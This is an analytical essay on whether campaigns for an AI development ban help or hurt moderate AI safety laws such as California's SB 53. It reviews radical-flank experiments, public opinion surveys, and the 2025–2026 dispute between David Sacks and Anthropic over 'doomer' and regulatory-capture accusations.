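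Historical records such as Haines's are hard to interpret because the moderates' success may have led to the radical tactics, rather than the reverse. A group losing members to a successful moderate rival might turn to sabotage to get attention, which would make it look as if the sabotage had helped the moderates. Donors to civil rights groups may also have had other reasons for giving more in the 1960s.

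Other research has found that radical tactics can do harm. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which a Green party lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for an anti-austerity movement. These cases involved property damage or violence, which PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute have never used.

### Demands and tactics tested separately

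*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) is the most useful study for judging ban advocacy. Its two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, varied a group's demands independently of its tactics.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Participants read about a group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on farms, and rated their support for it.

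The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate change. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments and educated the public.

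The table shows average support for the second, moderate group. The figures for demands are simple averages of the published results for each condition.

| What people had read about the first group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate demands | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical demands | 5.15 | 71.5 |

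Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderates in both experiments, by amounts unlikely to be due to chance. Radical demands had almost no effect on support for the moderates, though they greatly reduced support for the group that made them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

The comparison closest to ban advocacy is among participants who read about a first group that protested peacefully. In one experiment, their support for the moderates was 4.90 when the first group's demands were moderate and 5.12 when they were radical. In the climate experiment, the figures were 68.4 and 70.2 out of 100. Support was higher after radical demands in both experiments, but both differences could easily be due to chance. If the conditions had equal numbers of participants, the climate result makes it unlikely that the radical demand reduced support for the moderates by more than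 about two points.

This is good evidence that extreme demands don't automatically cause a large drop in support for moderate groups. People who read about a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year, which is at least as drastic as halting the training of large AI models, did not turn against a group that lobbied for less.

Nobody told participants in these experiments that the radical and moderate groups were secretly the same, which is the claim that matters most here in the AI debate. Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents who persuaded the public of this could shrink or even reverse the benefit to the moderate group, but they did not test it. They also warned that participants read about both groups within minutes, which may encourage contrast. People who hear about a radical group months before they hear about a moderate bill may remember only that both had something to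 do with stopping AI.

AI campaigners may also be harder to tell apart than the invented groups were. The Future of Life Institute organized the pause letter, funds PauseAI and supported SB 1047. Opponents can truthfully tell voters about these ties, which is information that participants in the experiments didn't have.

### Experiments with violent groups

Dasch and colleagues defined a radical flank by its methods rather than its demands. In their first study, 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about two groups protesting a university's cuts to environmentally friendly catering. The first group was always peaceful. The second was peaceful in one version, but in the other it harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. Average support for the first group was 3.36 out of 7 when the second group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent.

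In the second study, 455 Americans read an article about protests against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could have been chance. The gain was clearer among people who already sympathized with environmental causes. The violent group lost support when readers could compare it with a peaceful one.

The fracking article said that the groups had once been a single organization and had split over tactics, while the catering article gave no such history. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the weaker result in the fracking study. If so, even a neutral mention of shared origins reduces the benefit a moderate group gets from contrast with an extreme one, which may matter for AI. But the studies also differed in country, subject and the kind of violence, so the explanation is a guess.

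*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering study with 127 Americans and found practically no difference in support for the peaceful group. This result makes an effect as large as the original unlikely, but a sample of this size could easily have missed an effect a third as large. A violent flank probably helps less than the first study suggested, and it may not help in every setting.

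These results are more relevant to the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 than to the pause letter. They give some reason to doubt that the attack made people dislike moderate safety groups. But newspaper readers in the experiments could clearly see which group had been violent, whereas after the real attack, officials and commentators blamed "doomers" in general.

### The Just Stop Oil survey

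The best-known evidence from a real protest comes from a survey about Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London from November 7 to 11, 2022. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people on November 4, before the blockade, and 1,415 of the same people again between November 14 and 21 (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*).

Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result, but the research also appeared in a scientific journal (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil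 tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab and worked on the survey, told Grist it was "like a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

The survey had no comparison group of people who had not lived through the blockade. The annual United Nations climate summit took place during the same two weeks, and news from it might have made people warmer toward environmental groups. People who follow the news closely could also have learned more about both organizations at the same time.

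Even if the blockade caused the whole increase, that would show the effect of a change in tactics rather than demands. The survey's questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, treats an end to new oil and gas licenses as a demand of both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, which pursued it in different ways. PauseAI and the sponsors of SB 53 don't block motorways, and their demands differ much more than those of the two climate groups.

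### Does dislike of protesters spread to their cause?

Several recent studies suggest that people who dislike a campaign usually don't turn against the policies associated with it. This matters for moderate AI bills because they are policies, not organizations.

Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested reactions to radical climate protests among 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in Britain, as Anthropocene Magazine reported in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building, which was an oil company's headquarters or a shop. They thought the blockaders less moral and supported their group less. But in the British study, which asked more detailed questions, reading about the blockade increased people's concern about climate change and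 their intention to act on it. The researchers varied the activists' tactics and targets, but not their demands.

Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, tested how real news articles about disruptive protests affect readers. Some participants read about a blocked motorway in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain, while others read nothing. The two groups did not differ in their concern about climate change or willingness to act on it, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025). For a larger British experiment, Vandeweerdt's team randomly selected 100 articles from two years of mainstream coverage of disruptive environmental protests. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary effects on public opinion that varied but were more often positive than negative. News coverage of such protests is often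 openly hostile, so real articles are a tougher test than a researcher's neutral description.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, also looked at politicians' responses. They concluded that the protests had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's plans to cut emissions to net zero. They were less sure about the effect on support for the climate movement and on how harshly the government treated protesters.

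None of this research rules out damage from hostile descriptions. *Do Words Matter (2026)* found that the way the media described climate activists was associated with how people judged them, and that these judgments were associated with people's willingness to bear a cost to support climate action. Such descriptions are more like the "doomer" label than throwing soup at paintings is, but they are descriptions of activists, and a voter could despise Eliezer Yudkowsky and still want AI companies to report accidents.

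The results could also be too optimistic for AI, because most people had an opinion about climate change long before protesters blocked the M25. Many voters have never heard of a frontier safety law, and someone without an opinion on one may rely more on who seems to support it.

### Extinction as a message about AI

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about one kind of harm from AI, then answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index of their answers, the message about environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and the one about human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study.

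The index ranks messages against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. The extinction message's last place shows that a campaigner with only one leaflet to hand out would do better to write about something else. It does not show that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to support a law. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned experiments in both Britain and the United States, but the published trial covers only Britain, and Americans may react differently.

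*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, argues that campaigners should talk about nearer harms for this reason. A summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which helped write the paper, lists psychological obstacles to thinking about extinction: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. These obstacles could explain why people ignore a warning, but they give people no particular reason to oppose a safety plan.

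The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different fear, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms such as bias and misinformation. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

This finding weakens one common complaint about ban advocates, at least as it applies to the public. The finding is less informative about legislatures, which have limited time. A committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to extinction can't use it to discuss hiring software, even if every member is still concerned about both.

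Neither experiment tested a demand for a ban. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about danger, and both ban advocates and supporters of SB 1047 have made it. A person might find the claim convincing but a ban absurd, or want a ban because of job losses. To measure the effect of a radical demand, researchers would have to vary the demand while keeping the warning the same.

### Do people separate bans from regulation?

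Contrast works only if people see a difference between a ban and a milder rule. Surveys can test this by asking the same people about both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI.

Many of the same factors predicted support for slowing AI and support for bans. People who saw AI as risky and people who trusted the government were more likely to favor both, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to favor either. This suggests that many Americans see a ban as a stronger version of slowing AI. A campaign for a ban might therefore appeal to people who like moderate rules instead of driving them away.

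The survey's "soft" option was still more drastic than a law like SB 53. Bullock and colleagues used "soft" to mean slowing development without direct enforcement, whereas SB 53 has legal penalties but isn't meant to slow development. The survey also predates every major fight over a state AI safety bill, so respondents had probably not heard opponents link such bills to doomers.

An experiment during the 2024 election campaign had a similar result. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, and the others read about more ordinary uses or nothing. Reading about deception increased support for strict regulation, including a complete ban on AI development, even though deceiving voters is a much less extreme danger than human extinction.

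The effect of ban advocacy is hard to judge from polls. If support for safety laws rises in the same month as a large protest for a pause, the protest may have caused the increase, but a scandal in the news could have caused both the protest and the increase.

More recent evidence shows public support for moderate proposals. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of invented AI policies. Policies that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than policies that put innovation first, and left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ on this. Even the less popular options got ratings above the middle of the scale, so people generally preferred some regulation to none. The survey did not offer a ban as an option.

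### How to test the "doomer" attack

None of the studies described here shows people a moderate AI bill with and without an attack on "doomers". Researchers could run such an experiment fairly cheaply:

1. Half of the participants read a news report about a lawful campaign for a worldwide halt to AI, and the other half read an unrelated report.
2. Everyone reads the same neutral summary of a bill like SB 53.
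3. A third of each half reads no criticism of the bill, a third reads that it would cost jobs, and a third reads that it is the work of doomers who want AI stopped.
4. Everyone says whether they support the bill.

The criticism about jobs is necessary because almost any attack might reduce support. Researchers need to know whether the "doomer" attack does more damage than an ordinary one. The news report is necessary because the label might work just as well on people who have never heard of a ban campaign. These invented results show what the experiment could reveal:

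| Support for the bill | No attack | Attack about jobs | "Doomer" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated report | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| Report on the ban campaign | 61% | 53% | 47% |

In this example, the ban campaign slightly helps the bill when nobody attacks it, as contrast would predict. The "doomer" attack lowers support for the bill by 5 points among people who read the unrelated report and by 14 points among people who read about the campaign, so the campaign makes the attack 9 points more damaging. Without the campaign, opponents would do better to talk about jobs.

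If the two rows had been the same, the label's effect would not have depended on the campaign, and it would be unfair to blame ban advocates for it. Researchers would need almost 1,000 people in each of the six groups, or nearly 6,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point difference.

The experiment would be harder to interpret now than in 2023, because after the warnings of September 2026, many participants who read the unrelated report would already have heard about calls to stop AI. Researchers could ask participants what they had heard before, but people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways that could also affect their answers.

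### Why voters are a poor guide to officials

A change in public opinion affects a bill only if officials respond to it. Most Californians supported SB 1047 in the poll whose wording both sides accepted, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 U.S. policy questions spanning two decades and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Organized interests and wealthy people had much more influence. Public pressure probably matters more on issues that decide elections, but voters had rarely ranked AI safety among them before late 2026.

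Officials also learn about AI campaigners differently from participants in experiments, who just read two short descriptions. A state senator may hear from the same groups for years, meet their staff, know who funds them, and listen to lobbyists who present the groups as one movement. This knowledge could help the senator tell a disclosure law from a ban, or it could make the groups' shared donors look more suspicious.

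Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did. This group was also more inclined to let governments rather than companies make the rules. Legislators often come from this group, but most people in it have never voted on a bill or raised money for a campaign.

A survey of lawmakers would be more direct, but it would have trouble detecting small effects. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, and most ignore researchers' questionnaires. If 600 took part in the experiment described above, each group would have 100 members. The smallest difference researchers could reliably detect would then be about 28 percentage points, three times the one in the invented results. Legislators might also be unwilling to admit, even anonymously, that an insult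 had changed their minds about a law.

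## Would opponents have used the label without any ban advocates?

Nobody can observe how opponents would have acted since 2023 if the pause letter, PauseAI and Yudkowsky's Time article had never existed. The best available evidence is how they treated people who wanted AI regulated but had never asked for a halt. Anthropic is the most useful case because it builds the technology that ban advocates want to stop.

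### The charge against Anthropic

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but when people turn on the light with AI, they find "a real and mysterious creature". Clark expected AI to achieve a great deal but was "deeply afraid" of it, partly because AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend.

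Clark's proposals were much milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to make AI companies publish data about jobs, users' mental health and models that misbehave. He did not ask for a pause, and he expected the leading laboratories to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure for training AI the following year. He was easier to attack where he predicted a crisis and noted that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit fear, though Clark was arguing for transparency rules before the crisis came.

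David Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The second claim was implausible. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring software, and Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53.

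Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. That same week, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also questioned the motives of some safety groups. He and Sacks separately alleged that certain advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to Zeff (2025) in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

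Clark found the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure rules for AI to the labels on food and medicine. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He praised Vice President JD Vance's remarks on AI, mentioned a $200 million defense agreement, and denied that Anthropic wanted to hurt startups, which were among its most important customers. He said SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

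The exemption is a good but incomplete answer to the charge of regulatory capture. If compliance cost $2 million a year, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on it. A rival that had just passed $500 million would spend 0.4 percent. The law would give Anthropic a slight advantage over that rival, but it seems too small to justify an elaborate strategy.

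The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti also doubted the accusation, judging in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology. He quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who thought Anthropic's employees were sincere but accused the company of making it acceptable for anybody to build AI. People who wanted AI stopped were therefore attacking Anthropic too, but this did not protect it from Sacks.

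### How the charge changed in 2026

Sacks repeated his accusation on the *All-In* podcast on March 27, 2026, the month he left his post as AI adviser to help lead the president's council of science advisers. He said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America. He acknowledged that the company's motives might be ideological, but thought the rules would protect big companies from new competitors either way. Anthropic did want strict controls on selling chips to China, but SB 53 lets a company release a model without anyone's permission.

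In August, Sacks made the charge again on *All-In*, where another investor, Gavin Baker, blamed Amodei for fueling the public's dislike of AI. Amodei replied to Baker on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to design rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

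By September, Anthropic's requests had changed, and Amodei was calling for an industry slowdown, which brought him much closer to the ban advocates. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down voluntarily, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. The next day he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

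Sacks complained in 2025 that Anthropic would profit from disclosure rules, and in 2026 that it would profit from a coordinated slowdown. By then the company had moved a long way toward the ban advocates' position, but his complaint had hardly changed. Some supporters of regulation were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

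### What the Anthropic case can show

The dispute is good evidence that opponents could accuse a company of spreading fear even when it had not asked for a ban. Staying away from ban advocates therefore gives a moderate group little protection. Sacks also had several reasons to dislike Anthropic that were unrelated to extinction. The company had opposed the federal moratorium and hired former Biden officials, and Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks had also accused the company of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

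The case is weaker evidence of what would have happened without any ban advocates. By October 2025, Sacks's readers had been hearing about doomers for more than two years, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book a month earlier. An accusation of fear-mongering might have persuaded fewer people if nobody had been demanding a worldwide halt.

But only one of the four arguments behind the label, the charge of extremism, depends on someone demanding a ban. Andreessen also called people "doomers" for worrying about unemployment, and trade groups dismissed worries about children's chatbots as "evidence-free".

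### The case that ban advocates supply the ammunition

The best argument on the other side is that calls for a ban give opponents a quick attack that can sway people who don't follow AI policy. A lobbyist with thirty seconds to talk to a busy state senator would need most of that time to explain regulatory capture, but only five seconds to say that the people behind a bill want to bomb data centers. The claim would be misleading, but the senator may never read the bill or find out who wrote the air-strike passage.

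Anton Leicht, the researcher who warned about "perceived crackpot protesters", makes this argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks "a movement creates ammunition" because it needs uncomfortable allies and simple messages, and some of its members will go too far. Few people know the detailed arguments about AI safety, so a protest in the news may be all that most people ever hear about it. Leicht points to the damage Sam Bankman-Fried's fall did to AI safety, and thinks visible protests could become a bigger story.

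In his first essay, Andreessen cited Yudkowsky's call for air strikes only ten weeks after it was published. This supports Leicht's view and means that ban advocacy helped shape the label from the beginning.

Opponents made little use of this material afterward. It does not appear in the formal letters against SB 1047 or in the reported advertisements against Alex Bores, which used immigration raids and Bankman-Fried instead. Without Yudkowsky's article, opponents would have lacked their harshest quotation about AI, but they would still have had plenty of other material.

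### Should moderates keep their distance?

Leicht published his essay two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He wanted donors to cut their ties to movement-building, and policy groups to avoid trying to benefit from protests or book launches. He accepted that radicals can sometimes help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate, which he thought unlikely when the same donors fund both.

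He also feared that an organized movement would make real public concern look fake. In his account, the federal moratorium failed in July 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He thought PauseAI had played only a small part compared with Steve Bannon. If activists had spent the previous year recruiting conservatives, he thought, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the angry calls to Congress as a paid campaign.

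But Sacks told Republicans in May 2025, before the book or the larger protests, that warnings about AI were "part of an influence operation", and he repeated the charge that November. Congressional leaders still dropped their second attempt at preemption a few weeks later, so the accusation doesn't seem to have discredited the opposition to preemption. Movement-building may still do the harm Leicht predicted.

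Leicht's other objection is that a movement can't change its demands quickly enough. His example is a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which PauseAI had proposed in 2024 and about thirty models had passed by the following year. But PauseAI had removed GPT-4 from its headline demand by early 2025, and it survived the change. A group with a few thousand supporters can probably change its demands more easily than a mass party could.

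Leicht preferred narrow groups that represent a real constituency, and gave Encode as an example because it campaigns on behalf of young people. But Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047 and signed a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute, and an opponent could have used those ties against it.

### Do ban advocates make moderates look reasonable?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made the opposite case in 2023, drawing on her experience in animal advocacy. Some animal welfare groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest outside them or break into farms. She thought the companies were more willing to make concessions to the negotiators because the alternative was worse. She also thought AI safety advocates had put nearly all their effort into quiet work with companies and officials. She argued that a public demand for a pause would make these advocates' requests seem modest and would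 put the burden on companies to prove that AI was safe.

Elmore also warned that the quiet approach carried its own reputational risk. Most people find it odd that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect the world from it. She predicted that they might suspect safety advocates inside the companies of regulatory capture, the accusation Sacks made against Anthropic two years later. If she is right, moderates who distance themselves from activists by working with AI companies only replace one damaging association with another.

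However, one of her arguments helps opponents. She welcomed regulation's power to slow an industry, noting that American environmental reviews take federal agencies 3.4 years on average, and she thought a few years' delay would be very valuable for AI. An opponent of a reporting law could quote her accurately to argue that the paperwork is meant to stop development, even though SB 53 does not make developers wait for a review to finish.

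In experiments on radical flanks, radical demands had almost no effect on support for moderate groups, which gives little support to either Elmore's or Leicht's view. California's fights over privacy and children's chatbots support Elmore's view more, because businesses became more accommodating when voters had a real chance of passing something stricter. But Congress has never come close to banning AI development, so companies have had little reason to accept a safety law to avoid a ban.

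Local bans on data centers are a more credible threat after the votes of November 2026. But publishing a safety plan won't calm residents who are angry about electricity bills, so companies may respond to this threat with concessions on power and water instead.

### Does moderate regulation need a mass movement?

PauseAI's leaders made a different argument in mid-2026. They described a politician who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes most of it, and then does nothing, because no voters have raised the subject and acting would mean fighting a powerful industry for no electoral reward. At the group's conference in Brussels that February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI leaves drafting laws to other organizations and wants to supply the voters who would make it safe for politicians to pass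 them.

The veto of SB 1047 fits this explanation. Most Californians favored the bill, but few cared enough for a veto to hurt Newsom politically, while the companies that opposed it cared a great deal.

It is less clear that PauseAI can supply what was missing. In February 2026 it helped organize a London protest that drew about 300 people, which it called the largest ever on AI safety. A San Francisco protest the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The people who defeated the federal moratorium were mostly defending children, musicians and the powers of the states, and those who voted against data centers were mostly defending their towns.

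Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates should join such people instead of trying to convert them. He thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Leicht objects that the resulting laws would then not address worries about extinction. PauseAI's experience partly supports Leicht. An Australian organizer for the group estimated that about half of the people who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, though the group kept bringing its meetings with politicians back to extinction.

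Governments can also act without a movement. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, as Kahn noted, though no organized group of voters had asked it to. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but said that another president can undo such decisions overnight and that only a constituency can make a costly policy last.

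### Should people simply say what they believe?

Some people in the field think that anyone who believes AI will probably kill everyone should tell the public, whether or not this helps a disclosure bill. Elmore wrote that keeping such warnings from the public felt wrong to her. Others have suggested that a moderate could say a pause would be best but isn't politically possible yet, and then support a smaller measure.

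Candor also has a practical advantage, because much of what Sacks and Weiss-Blatt allege is about hidden aims. If a group privately wants a ban but publicly asks only for transparency, opponents have a real secret to expose, which they would not have if the group called for a ban openly. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that outsiders find it hard to know "how much to trust stated motivations" in AI safety when those motivations so often lead to more power.

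Clark's speech shows the limits of this advantage. He said it was time to be clear about what he thought, and the next day Sacks accused him of running a strategy. But the hosts of *All-In* had attacked Anthropic five months earlier, so his honesty probably did the company little harm.

Honesty also doesn't require a campaigner who wants a ban to spend a meeting with a legislator arguing for one. The campaigner can spend it on whistleblower protections, as long as they answer truthfully if asked about a ban and don't denounce a demand they secretly share. Moderates who oppose a ban can honestly say so.

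### What would change each side's mind

These positions make different predictions, so some of the disagreement could be settled by evidence:

| Position | What should make its supporters doubt it |
|---|---|
| Moderates should keep apart from activists | Opponents attack groups with no activist ties as often and as harshly as groups that have them |
| Ban advocates make moderates look reasonable | Legislators cite calls for a ban when they reject milder bills, and never when they accept one |
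| Moderate bills need a mass movement | Strong safety laws pass without one, or members of the movement won't lobby for anything short of a pause |
| People should say what they believe | Candid groups lose meetings and sponsors that similar but quieter groups keep |

The treatment of Anthropic counts against the first position, though a single company with many political enemies is a small sample. California and New York passed safety laws without a mass movement behind them. This counts against the third position, though legislators had weakened both laws considerably before passing them. The evidence on the last position could show only that candor is politically damaging, and someone who thinks honesty is a duty could accept that damage.

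### Did disowning activists help anyone?

The clearest case of a moderate group cutting ties with an activist is the Center for AI Safety's split with John Sherman, a former television producer. The center, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. Clips then surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. According to Transformer, the center parted ways with him little more than two weeks after hiring him and said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

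There is no sign that the center's critics gave it any credit for dropping him, and they could reasonably have asked why it had hired him at all. The decision may still have spared the center worse attacks, especially after the firebombing of Sam Altman's house.

Others who tried to distance themselves had similar results. Open Philanthropy answered Sacks in November 2025 by saying that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", Fortune reported, but at Davos two months later he was still blaming pessimists. PauseAI forbids illegal protest and broke with the founders of Stop AI, but Krishnan blamed "doomers" in general for the attack on Altman's house. Amodei did better in September 2026, when Trump invited him to dinner at the White House days after the president's allies had attacked him. But by then Amodei had moved closer to the ban advocates by asking for a slowdown, and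 Trump probably invited him because his company was important.

No moderate group is known to have won better treatment by publicly disowning ban advocates. Few have tried, however, and a group that never had such ties gets no attention for avoiding them. SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm did not sponsor, met less resistance than SB 1047, which it did, but SB 53 also required much less of companies.
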